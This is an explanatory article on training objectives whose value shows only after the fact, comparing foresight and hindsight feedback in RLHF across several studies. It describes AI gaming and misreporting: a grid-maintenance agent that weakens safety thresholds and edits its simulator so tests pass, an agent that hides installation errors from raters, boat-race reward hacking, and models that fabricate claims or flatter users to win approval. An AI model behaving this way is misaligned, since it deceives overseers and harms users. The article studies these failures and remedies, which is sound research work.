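# Specifying learning objectives when the value of actions is revealed only after they are taken

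## When the value of an action becomes visible

Developers train most AI systems by scoring what a system does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The scores usually come within seconds or minutes of the action, but much of the good or harm comes later. Advice about a job proves sound or unsound over a year or more, and a careless change to the software that runs a power grid may have no noticeable effect until the next storm. Developers therefore have to find training signals for effects that nobody has seen yet and decide beforehand which effects should count.

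### Policies, rewards and proxies

A policy is a rule that determines what a system does next, given what it has observed so far. For a chatbot, the policy is the trained network that turns a conversation into a reply. A reward is a number attached to an action or its result, and reinforcement learning is the family of methods that adjust a policy to increase the reward its actions receive.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model how these fit together. An agent follows a policy, the environment turns the policy into an outcome, and a reward function scores the outcome. The model has two reward functions. The first, $r^*$, scores outcomes as the designer values them. Because $r^*$ is too complex to write down, the agent maximises an approximation, $\hat{r}$.

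Here, an objective is whatever training or a deployed system maximises, as someone wrote or measured it. True utility is how good an action turns out to be for the people it affects, whether or not anyone measures it. This is a broader standard than the designer's preferences, which Marklund and colleagues model. A proxy is a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of true utility.

Chatbots get much of their objective from human choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters pick the reply they prefer from several candidates. Developers commonly fit a neural network to these choices, derive a reward from its predictions, and train the chatbot to earn that reward. Because nobody writes a formula for a good answer, the objective depends on what raters are asked and what they can see when they choose. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*,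 think this works well where a person can judge success on the spot, such as whether code runs or an explanation is clear. For a system that helps people with their lives, they call momentary approval "an incomplete objective".

### Five moments in the life of an action

Suppose a small firm in another city offers a user a job that pays 20% more than her current one, and she asks an assistant whether to take it. Her case involves five moments.

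1. Someone writes the objective. Long before she types anything, the developer has decided that a good reply is one that raters prefer to the alternative.
2. The system acts. The assistant goes through salary, rent and prospects, and recommends accepting.
3. Someone rates the action. She finds the reply clear and encouraging and gives it a thumbs-up. In training, a paid rater would do the same job by choosing between this reply and another.
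4. The outcome appears. She moves, and over the next year finds out what the work is like and whether the firm is solvent.
5. Someone revises the objective. If news of her year ever reaches the developer, it can change what the next version learns from.

The thumbs-up is foresight feedback because the rater gives it before the outcome, based on a prediction of what the outcome will be. In hindsight feedback, the rater judges only after seeing a real or simulated outcome. Alignment can also be divided by when the model is changed. In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) call changes before deployment "forward" alignment and changes during or after it "backward" alignment. They class RLHF as forward, but concede that the distinction blurs for systems that keep learning in use.

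*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a large randomised trial of something close to the job-offer case. Most of the 2,302 UK participants spent 20 minutes discussing health, careers or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. Participants rated the conversation immediately and answered further questions two to three weeks later. About 75% of the advice groups said they had followed the advice, as did 64.8% of those who had discussed careers. The advice groups' well-being was no better than that of a control group who had chatted about hobbies. "Followed" is a loose measure, since 59.5% of the hobby group also reported following advice. Three weeks, though long for a chatbot study, is also a very short time in which to judge a career decision, since many people who accept an offer will not have started the job by then.

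### Why value shows late

Sometimes the outcome already exists but the rater cannot see it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates a shop in which the chatbot can always read the table of product features and the customer cannot. In one exchange, the customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and a model trained on immediate feedback claims that two of the three options have it, when neither does. The claim is false from the start, and although the customer finds out when the television arrives, access to the table would have revealed it immediately. Similarly, the small firm may already have lost its biggest client when the assistant recommends it.

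In other cases, the outcome that determines an action's value has not happened yet. On the day of the offer, no amount of access would reveal whether the user will get on with her new manager. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports that people felt more positive after talking to a relationship-seeking AI than to a relationship-avoiding one, by about 2.5 percentage points, but the benefit faded with repetition and a month of use did not improve psychosocial health. A participant who rated the first conversation highly would have accurately reported how it felt, but could not yet have observed the effects of continued use.

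Harm can also be too small to notice until it adds up. Anderson and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable reply each time, but weeks of such replies can delay an honest look at the situation, and raters who judge one reply at a time will not penalise that. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested something similar in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. In their three-week study of 1,364 people, some participants discussed personal matters every other day with an AI designed to agree with them, and others with a neutral one. The agreeable AI was rated more helpful and understanding in individual sessions, but its users reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale.

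That difference is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues had registered the measure as exploratory. Time spent with other people did not change. A single session can still reveal some effect. In a separate experiment, one agreeable conversation slightly raised the effort people expected to need before a friend or relative would understand them. Part of the problem is that asking raters "which reply is better?" does not reveal this change. Asking them a different question might have given an early warning.

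The remaining cause of delay is a context shift, a change after the objective was written that alters what the objective rewards or what people want. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, borrow an example from contracts: one party promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, and then a hurricane destroys the crop. The wording still calls for delivery, though neither party meant it to cover that case. Had the user told her assistant in spring to put salary first, and had a parent fallen ill in autumn, the instruction would have gone stale in much the same way. (The system can cause such shifts too, since its earlier answers may influence how people judge its later ones.)

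### Why lateness alone does not defeat an objective

None of this means that objectives fixed in advance cannot deal with late outcomes. "Maximise the user's health a year from now" is something a developer can write today. Liang and colleagues define a user's utility in just this forward-looking way:

$$U = \sum_{t=k}^{k+N} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t; \theta)$$

The conversation ends at step $k$, and the user then gets on with her life. At each later step $t$, $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is what she does, and $r$ is how much she values the combination, given her preferences $\theta$. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets the weight of later steps, and the horizon $N$ sets how far past the conversation consequences still count. A developer who knew her preferences could fix the formula before the conversation starts, but wouldn't know the resulting number until later.

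An objective can be measured late or be incomplete, and either defect can occur without the other. When a complete objective is measured late, the developer has to wait for the score. This delay is a real drawback, and it brings the problem of credit assignment, which means working out which earlier actions to reward or penalise for a later outcome. An incomplete objective leaves out something that matters, and waiting does not supply it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield recall a boat-racing game in which OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system learned to circle the point-scoring targets and never finish the race. This is reward hacking, which means earning high reward through behaviour the designers would reject if they understood it. It involved no delay, since anyone watching could see the behaviour at once.

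Anderson and colleagues make the same distinction when they discuss techniques that spread a late reward over earlier steps. These techniques help with credit assignment, but somebody still has to specify the long-horizon objective first. Specifying it in advance can fail in three ways, which correspond to $r$, $N$ and $\theta$ in the formula.

#### Nobody listed the effect

Here $r$ is incomplete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield trace such gaps to the causes economists give for incomplete contracts: the designer did not think of a contingency, did not consider it worth working out, or had no technique for including it. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies this argument to language models and describes a complete contract as practically infeasible, because it would need the right reward for every input-output pair.

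Marklund and colleagues illustrate the danger with a coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when sensor readings cross a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and modifies the simulator so that the tests still pass. The outage count falls while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. A designer who spots this can patch the reward, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible failures to list and exclude in advance.

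Marklund and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much information a safe objective must contain. This is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes in an adequate contingency plan, because any one of them may turn out to be unattainable. For the coding agent, they suggest a figure of millions or billions of terabytes. That figure is somewhat doubtful, though the point about enumeration is plausible without it. The basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other, and human values are surely more orderly than that. They argue that the figure can stay just as large in an extension that lets values be identical within clusters of outcomes, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

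The damage caused by an omission from an objective depends on what the system can affect. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) models a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and an agent whose reward covers only $J$ of them, where $J < L$ and resources are limited. It derives the exact conditions under which optimising the partial reward indefinitely drives overall utility arbitrarily low. Those conditions do not hold everywhere. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that whether an incomplete specification is unsafe depends on the task, the environment and the available actions. A chess program's objective omits nearly everything people value, but this is harmless because no legal move affects any of it.

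#### Measurement stops too early

An objective can measure the right quantity but stop measuring too soon, which makes $N$ too small. For example, a developer might ask the user about job satisfaction after three weeks, when her answer is a poor guide to how the year will go. This failure is easy to mistake for an unlisted effect, because both end with a high score and an unhappy user. They differ in whether the same measurement, taken later, would have caught the problem. A later survey would detect a collapse in the user's satisfaction in month six, but no survey of the user, however late, would detect that her move left a colleague with twice the work.

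#### The standard itself changes

The preferences $\theta$ in the formula have no time index, so they stay the same from the first step to the last, although people's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that a method for learning someone's reward function may evaluate the same events differently when run at different times. We should expect different evaluations from two runs 80 years apart.

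Some changes of mind are more troublesome than others. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) distinguishes changes due to learning from those due to drift, volition or transformation. If the user discovers that she never enjoyed managing people, her later judgement is better informed, and a developer could have aimed from the start at what she would want if she knew more. But if she comes to care less about money, her new preference is no more rational than the old one, and no fact about the job determines which of the two the advice should have served. A longer horizon makes this problem worse because her preferences have more time to change.

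### Matching remedies to failures

Hindsight feedback is the natural fix when the rater cannot see an outcome that already exists or that a simulation can plausibly supply. If measurement stops too early, developers can wait and train on the late outcome, taking care not to penalize sound decisions that turned out badly by chance. If waiting is impractical, they can use a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the late outcome. If no usable outcome will arrive in time, they can reward actions that an overseer (the person, group or model that supplies approval during training) expects to turn out well.

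Designers need to monitor an agent after deployment and revise its objective to address effects that nobody listed and harm that emerges only from many small effects. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent could keep updating its objective by learning from the designer's reactions to its behaviour, asking about outcomes it is unsure of, and learning from the environment what the designer wants. Similarly, parties to a contract can plan to renegotiate, leaving terms open because they expect to know more later.

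Standards that change also need revision, and there is a case for keeping options open until then. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) concludes that an agent that will learn its true objective only after a delay should stay able to pursue a wide range of plausible objectives. For the user with the job offer, that might mean renting out her flat for a year before deciding whether to sell it.

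## What ratings given before the outcome reward

Most training relies on foresight feedback because it is quick to collect. Anderson and colleagues note that a rater can judge which of two replies is better within a single session. But when the user with the job offer gives a thumbs-up, she is rating the year she imagines ahead, and the reply itself shaped much of what she imagines.

Suppose the assistant could have given either of two answers. One describes a lively small firm where she would rise quickly. The other mentions that small firms often fail and suggests asking how many clients this one has. The second would probably serve her better, but the first leaves her expecting a better year, so it gets the higher rating. Training then makes replies like the first more common. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, as long as ratings follow expectations and some replies raise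 expectations more than they improve the outcome.

RLHF learns from comparisons, so a rater who is equally overoptimistic about every reply does no damage, since she still ranks them correctly. Errors that vary with the output are harmful because training can increase them by changing the output. Anderson and colleagues describe a common example. A reply can comfort someone without agreeing with their reading of events, but when a rater picks a reply that does both, the choice doesn't show whether the rater liked the comfort or the agreement. Models trained on such choices learn to provide both together.

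### Raters who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, turn this argument into a theorem. Their agent sees the full state of the world, while the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file. Let $\vec{s}$ be the sequence of states the agent passes through and $G(\vec{s})$ its total reward by the rater's own standards. The rater sees $\vec{O}(\vec{s})$ and forms a belief $B$ about which sequences could have produced it. To the rater, the sequence is therefore worth

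$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec{s}) = \mathbb{E}_{\vec{s}\,' \sim B(\cdot \mid \vec{O}(\vec{s}))}\left[G(\vec{s}\,')\right]$$

which is the average true reward of everything that might have happened, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each possibility is. Given two sequences, the rater tends to choose the one with the higher $G_{\text{obs}}$, and does so more reliably when the gap is large.

Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it treats $G_{\text{obs}}$ as if it were $G$. A policy's average true reward is $J$, and the average reward it appears to earn is $J_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons and no randomness in what the rater sees, RLHF favours the policy with the highest $J_{\text{obs}}$.

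The rater can err in two directions. The overestimation error $E^+$ is the amount by which $G_{\text{obs}}$ exceeds $G$, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error $E^-$ is the amount by which it falls short. Averaging over everything a policy does gives

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + \overline{E}^+ - \overline{E}^-$$

so a policy can look better by being better, by causing more overestimation, or by causing less underestimation. Lang and colleagues define a failure for each of the last two routes, both relative to a reference policy, which here is the truly best one:

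- Deceptive inflation occurs when a policy raises the average overestimation error and also looks better to the rater.
- Overjustification occurs when a policy lowers the average underestimation error but earns less true reward.

They prove that if RLHF picks an inferior policy over the truly best one, the inferior policy must show at least one of these failures. The chosen policy looks better than the best policy but is worse, so its apparent value minus its true value must be larger than the best policy's. By the equation, this difference can be larger only if the chosen policy has more overestimation or less underestimation.

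Overjustification is the stranger of the two, because keeping a rater well informed sounds like a good thing. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next. In the job-offer case, the most useful reply might be one short question about the firm's clients. If the user would underrate such a short reply, training favours a long comparison of rents and salaries that shows effort but makes the question easy to miss.

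The rater in this model doesn't see part of the past, but the mathematics also covers a rater who doesn't see the future, as long as we treat every state after the rating as producing a blank observation. For example, someone who rates career advice on the day she gets it is in effect rating from a log whose entries for the following year are blank.

### A worked case

In Lang and colleagues' main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and then tries to install CUDA, a software package that needs them. Installing the drivers earns 1 point, and getting CUDA to work earns another 10. The agent loses 5 points if the CUDA installation fails, or 6 if it also hides the failure from the log, because the rater dislikes concealment. The total is therefore 11 for success, −4 for a visible failure, −5 for a hidden failure, and 1 for stopping after the drivers.

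Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time. If it fails and the agent has suppressed the error message, the log shows only the drivers, as it would if the agent had stopped after installing them. A rater who thinks the two explanations equally likely scores this log at −2, halfway between 1 for stopping and −5 for a hidden failure. A visible failure scores −4, so hiding a failure raises its rating by 2 points but lowers its true value by 1. Averaged over successes and failures, the policy of hiding errors has a true value of 3.0 and a rating of 4.5, while honest logging has a true value and a rating of 3.5. RLHF therefore selects the policy that hides errors, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

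A more suspicious rater can make RLHF switch to honest logging, but with these numbers the rater must be more than 83% sure that a silent log hides a failure.

A rater's suspicion can also lead RLHF to select a worse policy. Suppose that CUDA installs only 10% of the time, so the best policy is to stop after the drivers, and that the rater is 90% sure a silent log hides a failure. Stopping is worth 1 but looks to the rater as if it is worth −4.4. A visible attempt is worth −2.5 and the rater values it correctly, so RLHF selects it. This is overjustification, because the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail just to avoid looking as if it had hidden a failure.

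| Policy after installing the drivers | True value, 50% chance of success | Value to a rater with 50% suspicion | True value, 10% chance of success | Value to a rater with 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Attempt CUDA, log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Attempt CUDA, hide any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

In this example, if the chance of success is above zero but below a third, RLHF doesn't reach the right answer at any level of suspicion. Stopping always produces the ambiguous log, while an attempt with hidden errors produces it only when the attempt fails and otherwise gets credit for a visible success.

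A trusting rater can reward even less work. In a companion example, a successful installation of NumPy, a Python package, leaves no trace in the log by default. If the rater is confident enough that the lack of output means success, RLHF trains the agent to skip the installation, since the rater will give it credit anyway.

These results depend on the rater's beliefs staying fixed. If the agent in the first case always hid its errors, every silent log would conceal a failure, and a rater who knew this would score it at −5. Hiding would then score lower than honest logging, 3.0 against 3.5. Lang and colleagues confirm more generally that a rater who knows the policy exactly and reasons perfectly about it makes no error on average. They call this case unrealistic, which seems right, but it suggests that raters who learn how a system tends to behave can remove some of its advantage.

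Developers could instead try to correct for what the rater cannot see. Lang and colleagues tested this on the two installation tasks, using a synthetic rater whose beliefs they knew. In four settings where standard RLHF led to a bad choice, the corrected version led to a good one in three, though they attributed one of these successes to luck. The correction failed in the first case above. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings cannot rule out a reward function that gives credit for suppressing them. Real raters' beliefs are also much harder to know than a synthetic rater's.

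The theorem does not cover systems that describe their own results, such as an asset manager that tells a client her savings are growing when they are not. A chatbot's output consists largely of such descriptions, so the chatbot has more ways to influence a prediction than the agent with the log file.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the choices of an audience that never saw an outcome. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The audience was GPT-4o-mini playing 20 people with different biographies, each of whom compared two versions of a message and chose one.

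El and Zou then fine-tuned the models on the versions the majority preferred. In a variant they call text feedback, the models also learned to predict the reasons the audience gave. Each trained model competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new items per task, and GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation, disinformation and other faults. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

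One product was a case for a Garmin watch. The untrained model's pitch didn't mention the material. After training with text feedback, the pitch praised the case's "soft and flexible silicone material", although the product description didn't mention silicone. A buyer would find out what the case was made of when it arrived, but this audience judged the pitch without ever receiving the case, so the claim could only help the pitch.

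The table gives the results for text feedback. The gain is how many percentage points the trained model's win rate was above 50%, which would be a tie.

| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Fault checked | Share of messages, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.52 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.93 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.04 | Disinformation | 5.70% → 7.23% |
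| Elections | Llama | +4.87 | Disinformation | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.51 | Disinformation | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | +2.43 | Disinformation | 7.78% → 5.53% |

El and Zou summarise the sales result as a 6.3% increase in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from Llama models trained in different ways. The model with the 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing gained 5.93 points in sales. The evidence for that rise is also weak, because it comes entirely from one of three runs of the check. In the other two, the trained and untrained models had the same rate, 2.54%.

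Qwen's social media result is much firmer, since disinformation nearly tripled in every run, but Llama's disinformation fell on the same task. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales also rose, although its pitches hardly won more often, so fine-tuning may have made the model less accurate in ways that had little to do with persuasion. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric again rose on average, but election disinformation did not.

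The experiment supports a modest claim, that training for approval can increase false statements. It often did here, but by amounts that varied greatly with the model, the task and the audience. The persuasion carried over to real people in the one setting El and Zou tested, where participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Like the simulated audience, they chose before any product arrived. El and Zou suggest that real users might punish fabrications that a simulated audience lets through, because people can draw on outside knowledge.

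### Agreement as a way to earn approval

People can check false claims about a product. But when someone describes a quarrel and asks whether she behaved badly, a reply can raise her opinion of herself and of the assistant without stating anything false. Researchers call this kind of excessive agreement or flattery sycophancy.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

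Three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants then measured the effects of such agreement. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read either a reply that took their side or one that didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past over eight turns with a live model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or not.

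Agreement made people more confident that they were right, by about 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live conversations. It also made them less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about 28%, 21% and 10% respectively. Neither a warmer style nor telling participants that the reply came from a person made a significant difference to either result.

Participants nevertheless rated the agreeable replies as better. The difference was about 9% in both the imagined and the live conversations, according to the study's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). Participants also trusted the agreeable model more and said they were more likely to use it again, which is what "dependence" means in the study. A developer who trained a model on these ratings would train it to agree. The ratings also don't include the judgment of the other person in the quarrel,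 who might have received an apology.

Sycophantic replies were also less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view, which the preprint gives as a possible reason for the drop in willingness to repair. If that is the reason, the replies influenced the ratings partly by leaving things out, much as the agent in Lang and colleagues' example did with its error messages.

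This evidence does not fully establish that early ratings train harmful advisers. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on their participants' ratings, so they showed that an incentive exists but not what it produces. (OpenAI's rollback of an overly flattering GPT-4o update in 2025 suggests that the incentive operates in practice.) The researchers also measured willingness to repair the relationship immediately after the conversation, which is itself an early measure, and did not find out whether anyone apologised or whether the relationship suffered. Outside judges had agreed who was at fault in the imagined disputes, but nobody had judged the real conflicts, so some of those participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

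### A trial with a follow-up

The trial by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, did follow up with its participants. The researchers randomly assigned the 2,302 people to the hobby-chat control or one of eight advice groups. The advice groups covered every combination of three choices about the model's instructions: whether to stress safety, whether to ask for specific and actionable advice, and whether to include personal information about the participant.

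Participants answered questions about mood, anxiety, sleep, work and social life before the conversation, immediately after it, and at the follow-up, for which about 95% returned. Luettgau and colleagues combined the answers into one well-being score.

In the advice groups, 75.6% of people said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% in the control group. The model's instructions had little effect on this share. Only personal information reliably changed it, raising it from 73.6% to 77.7%. People were not noticeably more cautious when more was at stake. Among those who described their problem as very severe, 62% still followed the advice.

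Immediately after the conversation, well-being was slightly lower in the advice groups than in the control group, by 0.09 on the combined score. The control group had talked about hobbies and had a brief lift in mood. Two to three weeks later, that lift had faded and the difference was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Advice given with personal information improved well-being a little at the follow-up compared with advice given without it, but not beyond the level of the control group.

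An early score can therefore be too high or too low. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to make amends. Here, a developer who scored conversations by mood at the end would have marked down the personal advice for a drop in mood that did not last, and might have trained an assistant to talk about gardening instead.

Ratings collected at the follow-up were also hard to interpret. On a five-point scale, people who had followed the advice rated its effect on how they felt roughly one point higher than people who hadn't. The gap was just as large in the control group, which received advice about hobbies. Without that group, the gap would have looked like good evidence that the personal advice worked. Perhaps following any advice helps, or perhaps people who report following advice are also inclined to report feeling better.

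People who said at the end of the conversation that they intended to follow the advice were more likely to report having done so. Beyond this intention, their ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was had no clear connection with whether they followed it. In an exploratory analysis, people also followed advice more often when the model had flattered them, although its overall sycophancy score made no clear difference. The researchers did not vary flattery at random, so the people who received it may already have been more willing to act.

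The trial was limited to a single session with a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which is now old, and it relied on participants' own reports of whether they had followed the advice. The researchers also used a filter that replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them. Without it, just under 1% of participants would have seen at least one. Most participants brought fairly low-stakes problems, so the trial provides little evidence about people in crisis or those who consult a chatbot every day for months.

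## Rating actions after a real or simulated outcome

Asking users to rate a reply before they see its outcome rewards replies that raise expectations. The obvious remedy is to ask after the outcome, which developers can either wait for or simulate. Once a television has arrived, for example, its buyer can see its resolution instead of having to predict it, and the sales pitch can't change what she received.

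### Asking the same people again

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension, BITE, to collect ratings straight after a chatbot conversation and again later, when the user opened an email that seemed to be about the same matter. Eight people used it for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, an average of 44 hours apart.

They revised their trust rating for 40 of these conversations and lowered it for 32. They also lowered 20 of the 23 accuracy ratings they revised. One participant confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy because ChatGPT had described it, then learned from one of them that the policy was no longer in force.

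This evidence is weak. Of the five qualities, only trust changed by a statistically significant amount, and only barely (p = 0.045). Most of the conversations the extension captured were about homework, and a related email doesn't show that anyone acted on the advice. The study also had no comparison group that rated conversations twice without such a prompt, so some of the drop may come from rating the conversations again.

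A later rating also helps only if the person notices that things went badly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes real conversations in which users had acted on what an AI told them. Some regretted sending relationship messages the AI had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me". But most of those who had acted on distorted beliefs that the AI had endorsed, for example by relocating or ending a relationship, still held those beliefs. They would probably have praised the advice if asked to rate it again. The study could detect regret only when a user voiced it in the same conversation, so it will have missed some regret.

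Waiting for real outcomes is also slow, and the developer has to let people make bad decisions so that the model can learn from them. Some researchers also object that a system rewarded for real outcomes may learn to produce them by means its overseers don't understand.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang and colleagues designed Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS) to give raters hindsight without putting anyone through the consequences. A language model simulates what happens after the user acts, and the rater judges the assistant only after seeing the simulated outcome. They published the method in the Findings of ACL 2026.

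The method uses two definitions, both starting at step $k$, when the conversation ends. Let $s_k$ be the state of the world at that point, including facts the user doesn't know, such as whether the small firm has lost its biggest client. Let $z_k$ be her state of mind, which the conversation has shaped. $EU(s_k, z_k; \theta)$ is her expected utility from then on, the average of the sum $U$ over everything that could follow, given how someone in that state of mind would act.

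Her foresight value is

$$\overrightarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim b(\cdot \mid z_k)}\left[EU(s_k, z_k; \theta)\right]$$

where $b$ is her own belief about the state of the world. The hindsight value is

$$\overleftarrow{V} = \mathbb{E}_{s_k \sim P^W(\cdot \mid z^W)}\left[EU(s_k, z_k; \theta)\right]$$

where $P^W$ is the simulator's belief and $z^W$ is the information the simulator works from.

The two formulas differ only in where $s_k$ comes from. Her state of mind $z_k$ appears inside both expectations because what she does next depends on what the assistant told her. In the foresight value, $z_k$ also determines what she believes about the world, so a reply can score higher by being persuasive.

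For example, suppose the job is worth 10 to the user if the firm is sound and −10 if it isn't, declining is worth 0, and 60% of firms like this one are sound. An encouraging reply leaves her 90% confident that the firm is sound, and she accepts. The reply's foresight value is $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 10 = 8$. A more careful reply leaves her 60% confident and prompts her to ask about the firm's clients, so that she accepts only if the firm is sound. Its foresight value is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$, so training on her immediate ratings would favour the encouraging reply. A simulator that uses the 60% figure values the encouraging reply at $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 10 = 2$ and the careful one still at 6, so the careful reply ranks higher.

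### The training procedure

One round of RLHS goes as follows.

1. The user talks to the assistant.
2. She makes a decision, such as which television to buy.
3. A world model simulates what follows from the decision. When a language model does this job, developers can leave the conversation out of its prompt, so that nothing the assistant said affects the simulated result.
4. The rater looks at the simulated outcome together with the conversation and gives a rating.
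5. The developer trains the assistant on these ratings with any standard RLHF method.

Liang and colleagues worked mainly with the simulated shop. Each customer sees three options from one of ten product categories and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution. Every option has eight features, and a table that only the chatbot can read lists each feature as present, absent or unspecified. The customer then buys one option or nothing.

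Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, played the customer, gave the ratings and simulated the outcomes. No humans took part in the training. Because the same model could do every job, only the contents of each prompt separated the simulator from the conversation. The simulated customer dealt with two shops' chatbots and chose the one whose service she preferred. Each assistant learned from 10,000 such comparisons.

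In step 4, the rater receives either limited information about the outcome (partial hindsight), such as whether the television she bought has 8K resolution, or complete information (oracle hindsight).

### How long the simulation has to run

A simulation has to stop somewhere, and Liang and colleagues prove a bound on what is lost by stopping after $N$ steps. Take two policies for the assistant. Let $\Delta U$ be the true difference in the utility they bring the user, and $\Delta U_N$ the difference that a rater would find by counting only the first $N$ steps. If the reward at each step lies between $\underline{r}$ and $\bar{r}$, then

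$$\left|\Delta U_N - \Delta U\right| \le \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(\bar{r} - \underline{r})}{1 - \gamma}$$

At each step $t$ after step $N$, which the rater did not see, the two policies' rewards can differ by at most the full range of the reward, discounted by $\gamma^t$. The proof sums these terms from step $N+1$ onwards to get the expression on the right.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a reward range of 1, the bound is 9 at $N = 0$, about 3.1 at $N = 10$ and about 0.05 at $N = 50$. Two policies can differ in value by at most 10 with these settings, so the bound is almost uninformative at $N = 0$ but tight at $N = 50$.

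Much of this improvement comes from the discount factor. If a step is a week, $\gamma = 0.9$ gives the fiftieth week about half a percent of the weight of the present one, which amounts to assuming that the user hardly cares about next year. With $\gamma = 0.99$, which seems closer to how people think about a career, the bound at $N = 50$ is about 60 out of a possible 100, and it takes more than 750 steps to fall to 0.05.

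The bound covers only the error from cutting the future short. It assumes that the first $N$ steps are correct, but a language model may predict them wrongly. If the simulator overstates the reward from one of the two policies by 0.1 at every step, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $N = 50$ this adds an error of about 1, twenty times the largest possible truncation error. A longer simulation reduces the truncation error but adds more steps that could be wrong.

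A second theorem extends the bound to a rater who compares two outcomes and picks the better one with a probability that grows with the gap between them. With a long enough horizon, her choices come arbitrarily close to those of someone who saw the whole future. Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case $N = 0$. This fits slightly oddly with the rest of their argument, because a rater with $N = 0$ ignores the future, while the customer who thinks she is getting an 8K television makes a definite but mistaken prediction. The argument that hindsight prevents manipulation rests on the two definitions, and the bound adds little to it.

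### What hindsight did to the shopping assistant

In the shop, true utility is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if she buys something that fails her requirement. If the product meets the requirement, utility is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price she paid, so the maximum is 1. Liang and colleagues rescaled satisfaction to the same range, −1 to 1.

The table shows Llama-2-7b, a small open-weight model, after training with PPO (proximal policy optimisation). In PPO, the assistant keeps generating new replies and learns from the scores they get from a reward model, the network fitted to the raters' choices.

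| When the rater judged | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before any outcome | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After an outcome simulated by Llama-2-7b | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings produced an assistant that customers rated highly but that served them badly. Its average utility was −0.71, and since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their one requirement. Training on hindsight ratings raised average utility above zero, even when the assistant's own base model simulated the outcomes, which it does less accurately.

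Immediate ratings did less damage with DPO (direct preference optimisation), which adjusts the assistant directly from recorded comparisons. Utility was −0.51 with DPO and −0.71 with PPO. We should expect this if the training signal is at fault, because PPO lets the assistant keep searching for replies that the faulty signal rewards. With hindsight ratings, both methods reached 0.18. The same pattern appeared with Llama-3-8b in two other simulated settings, restaurant recommendations and course advising.

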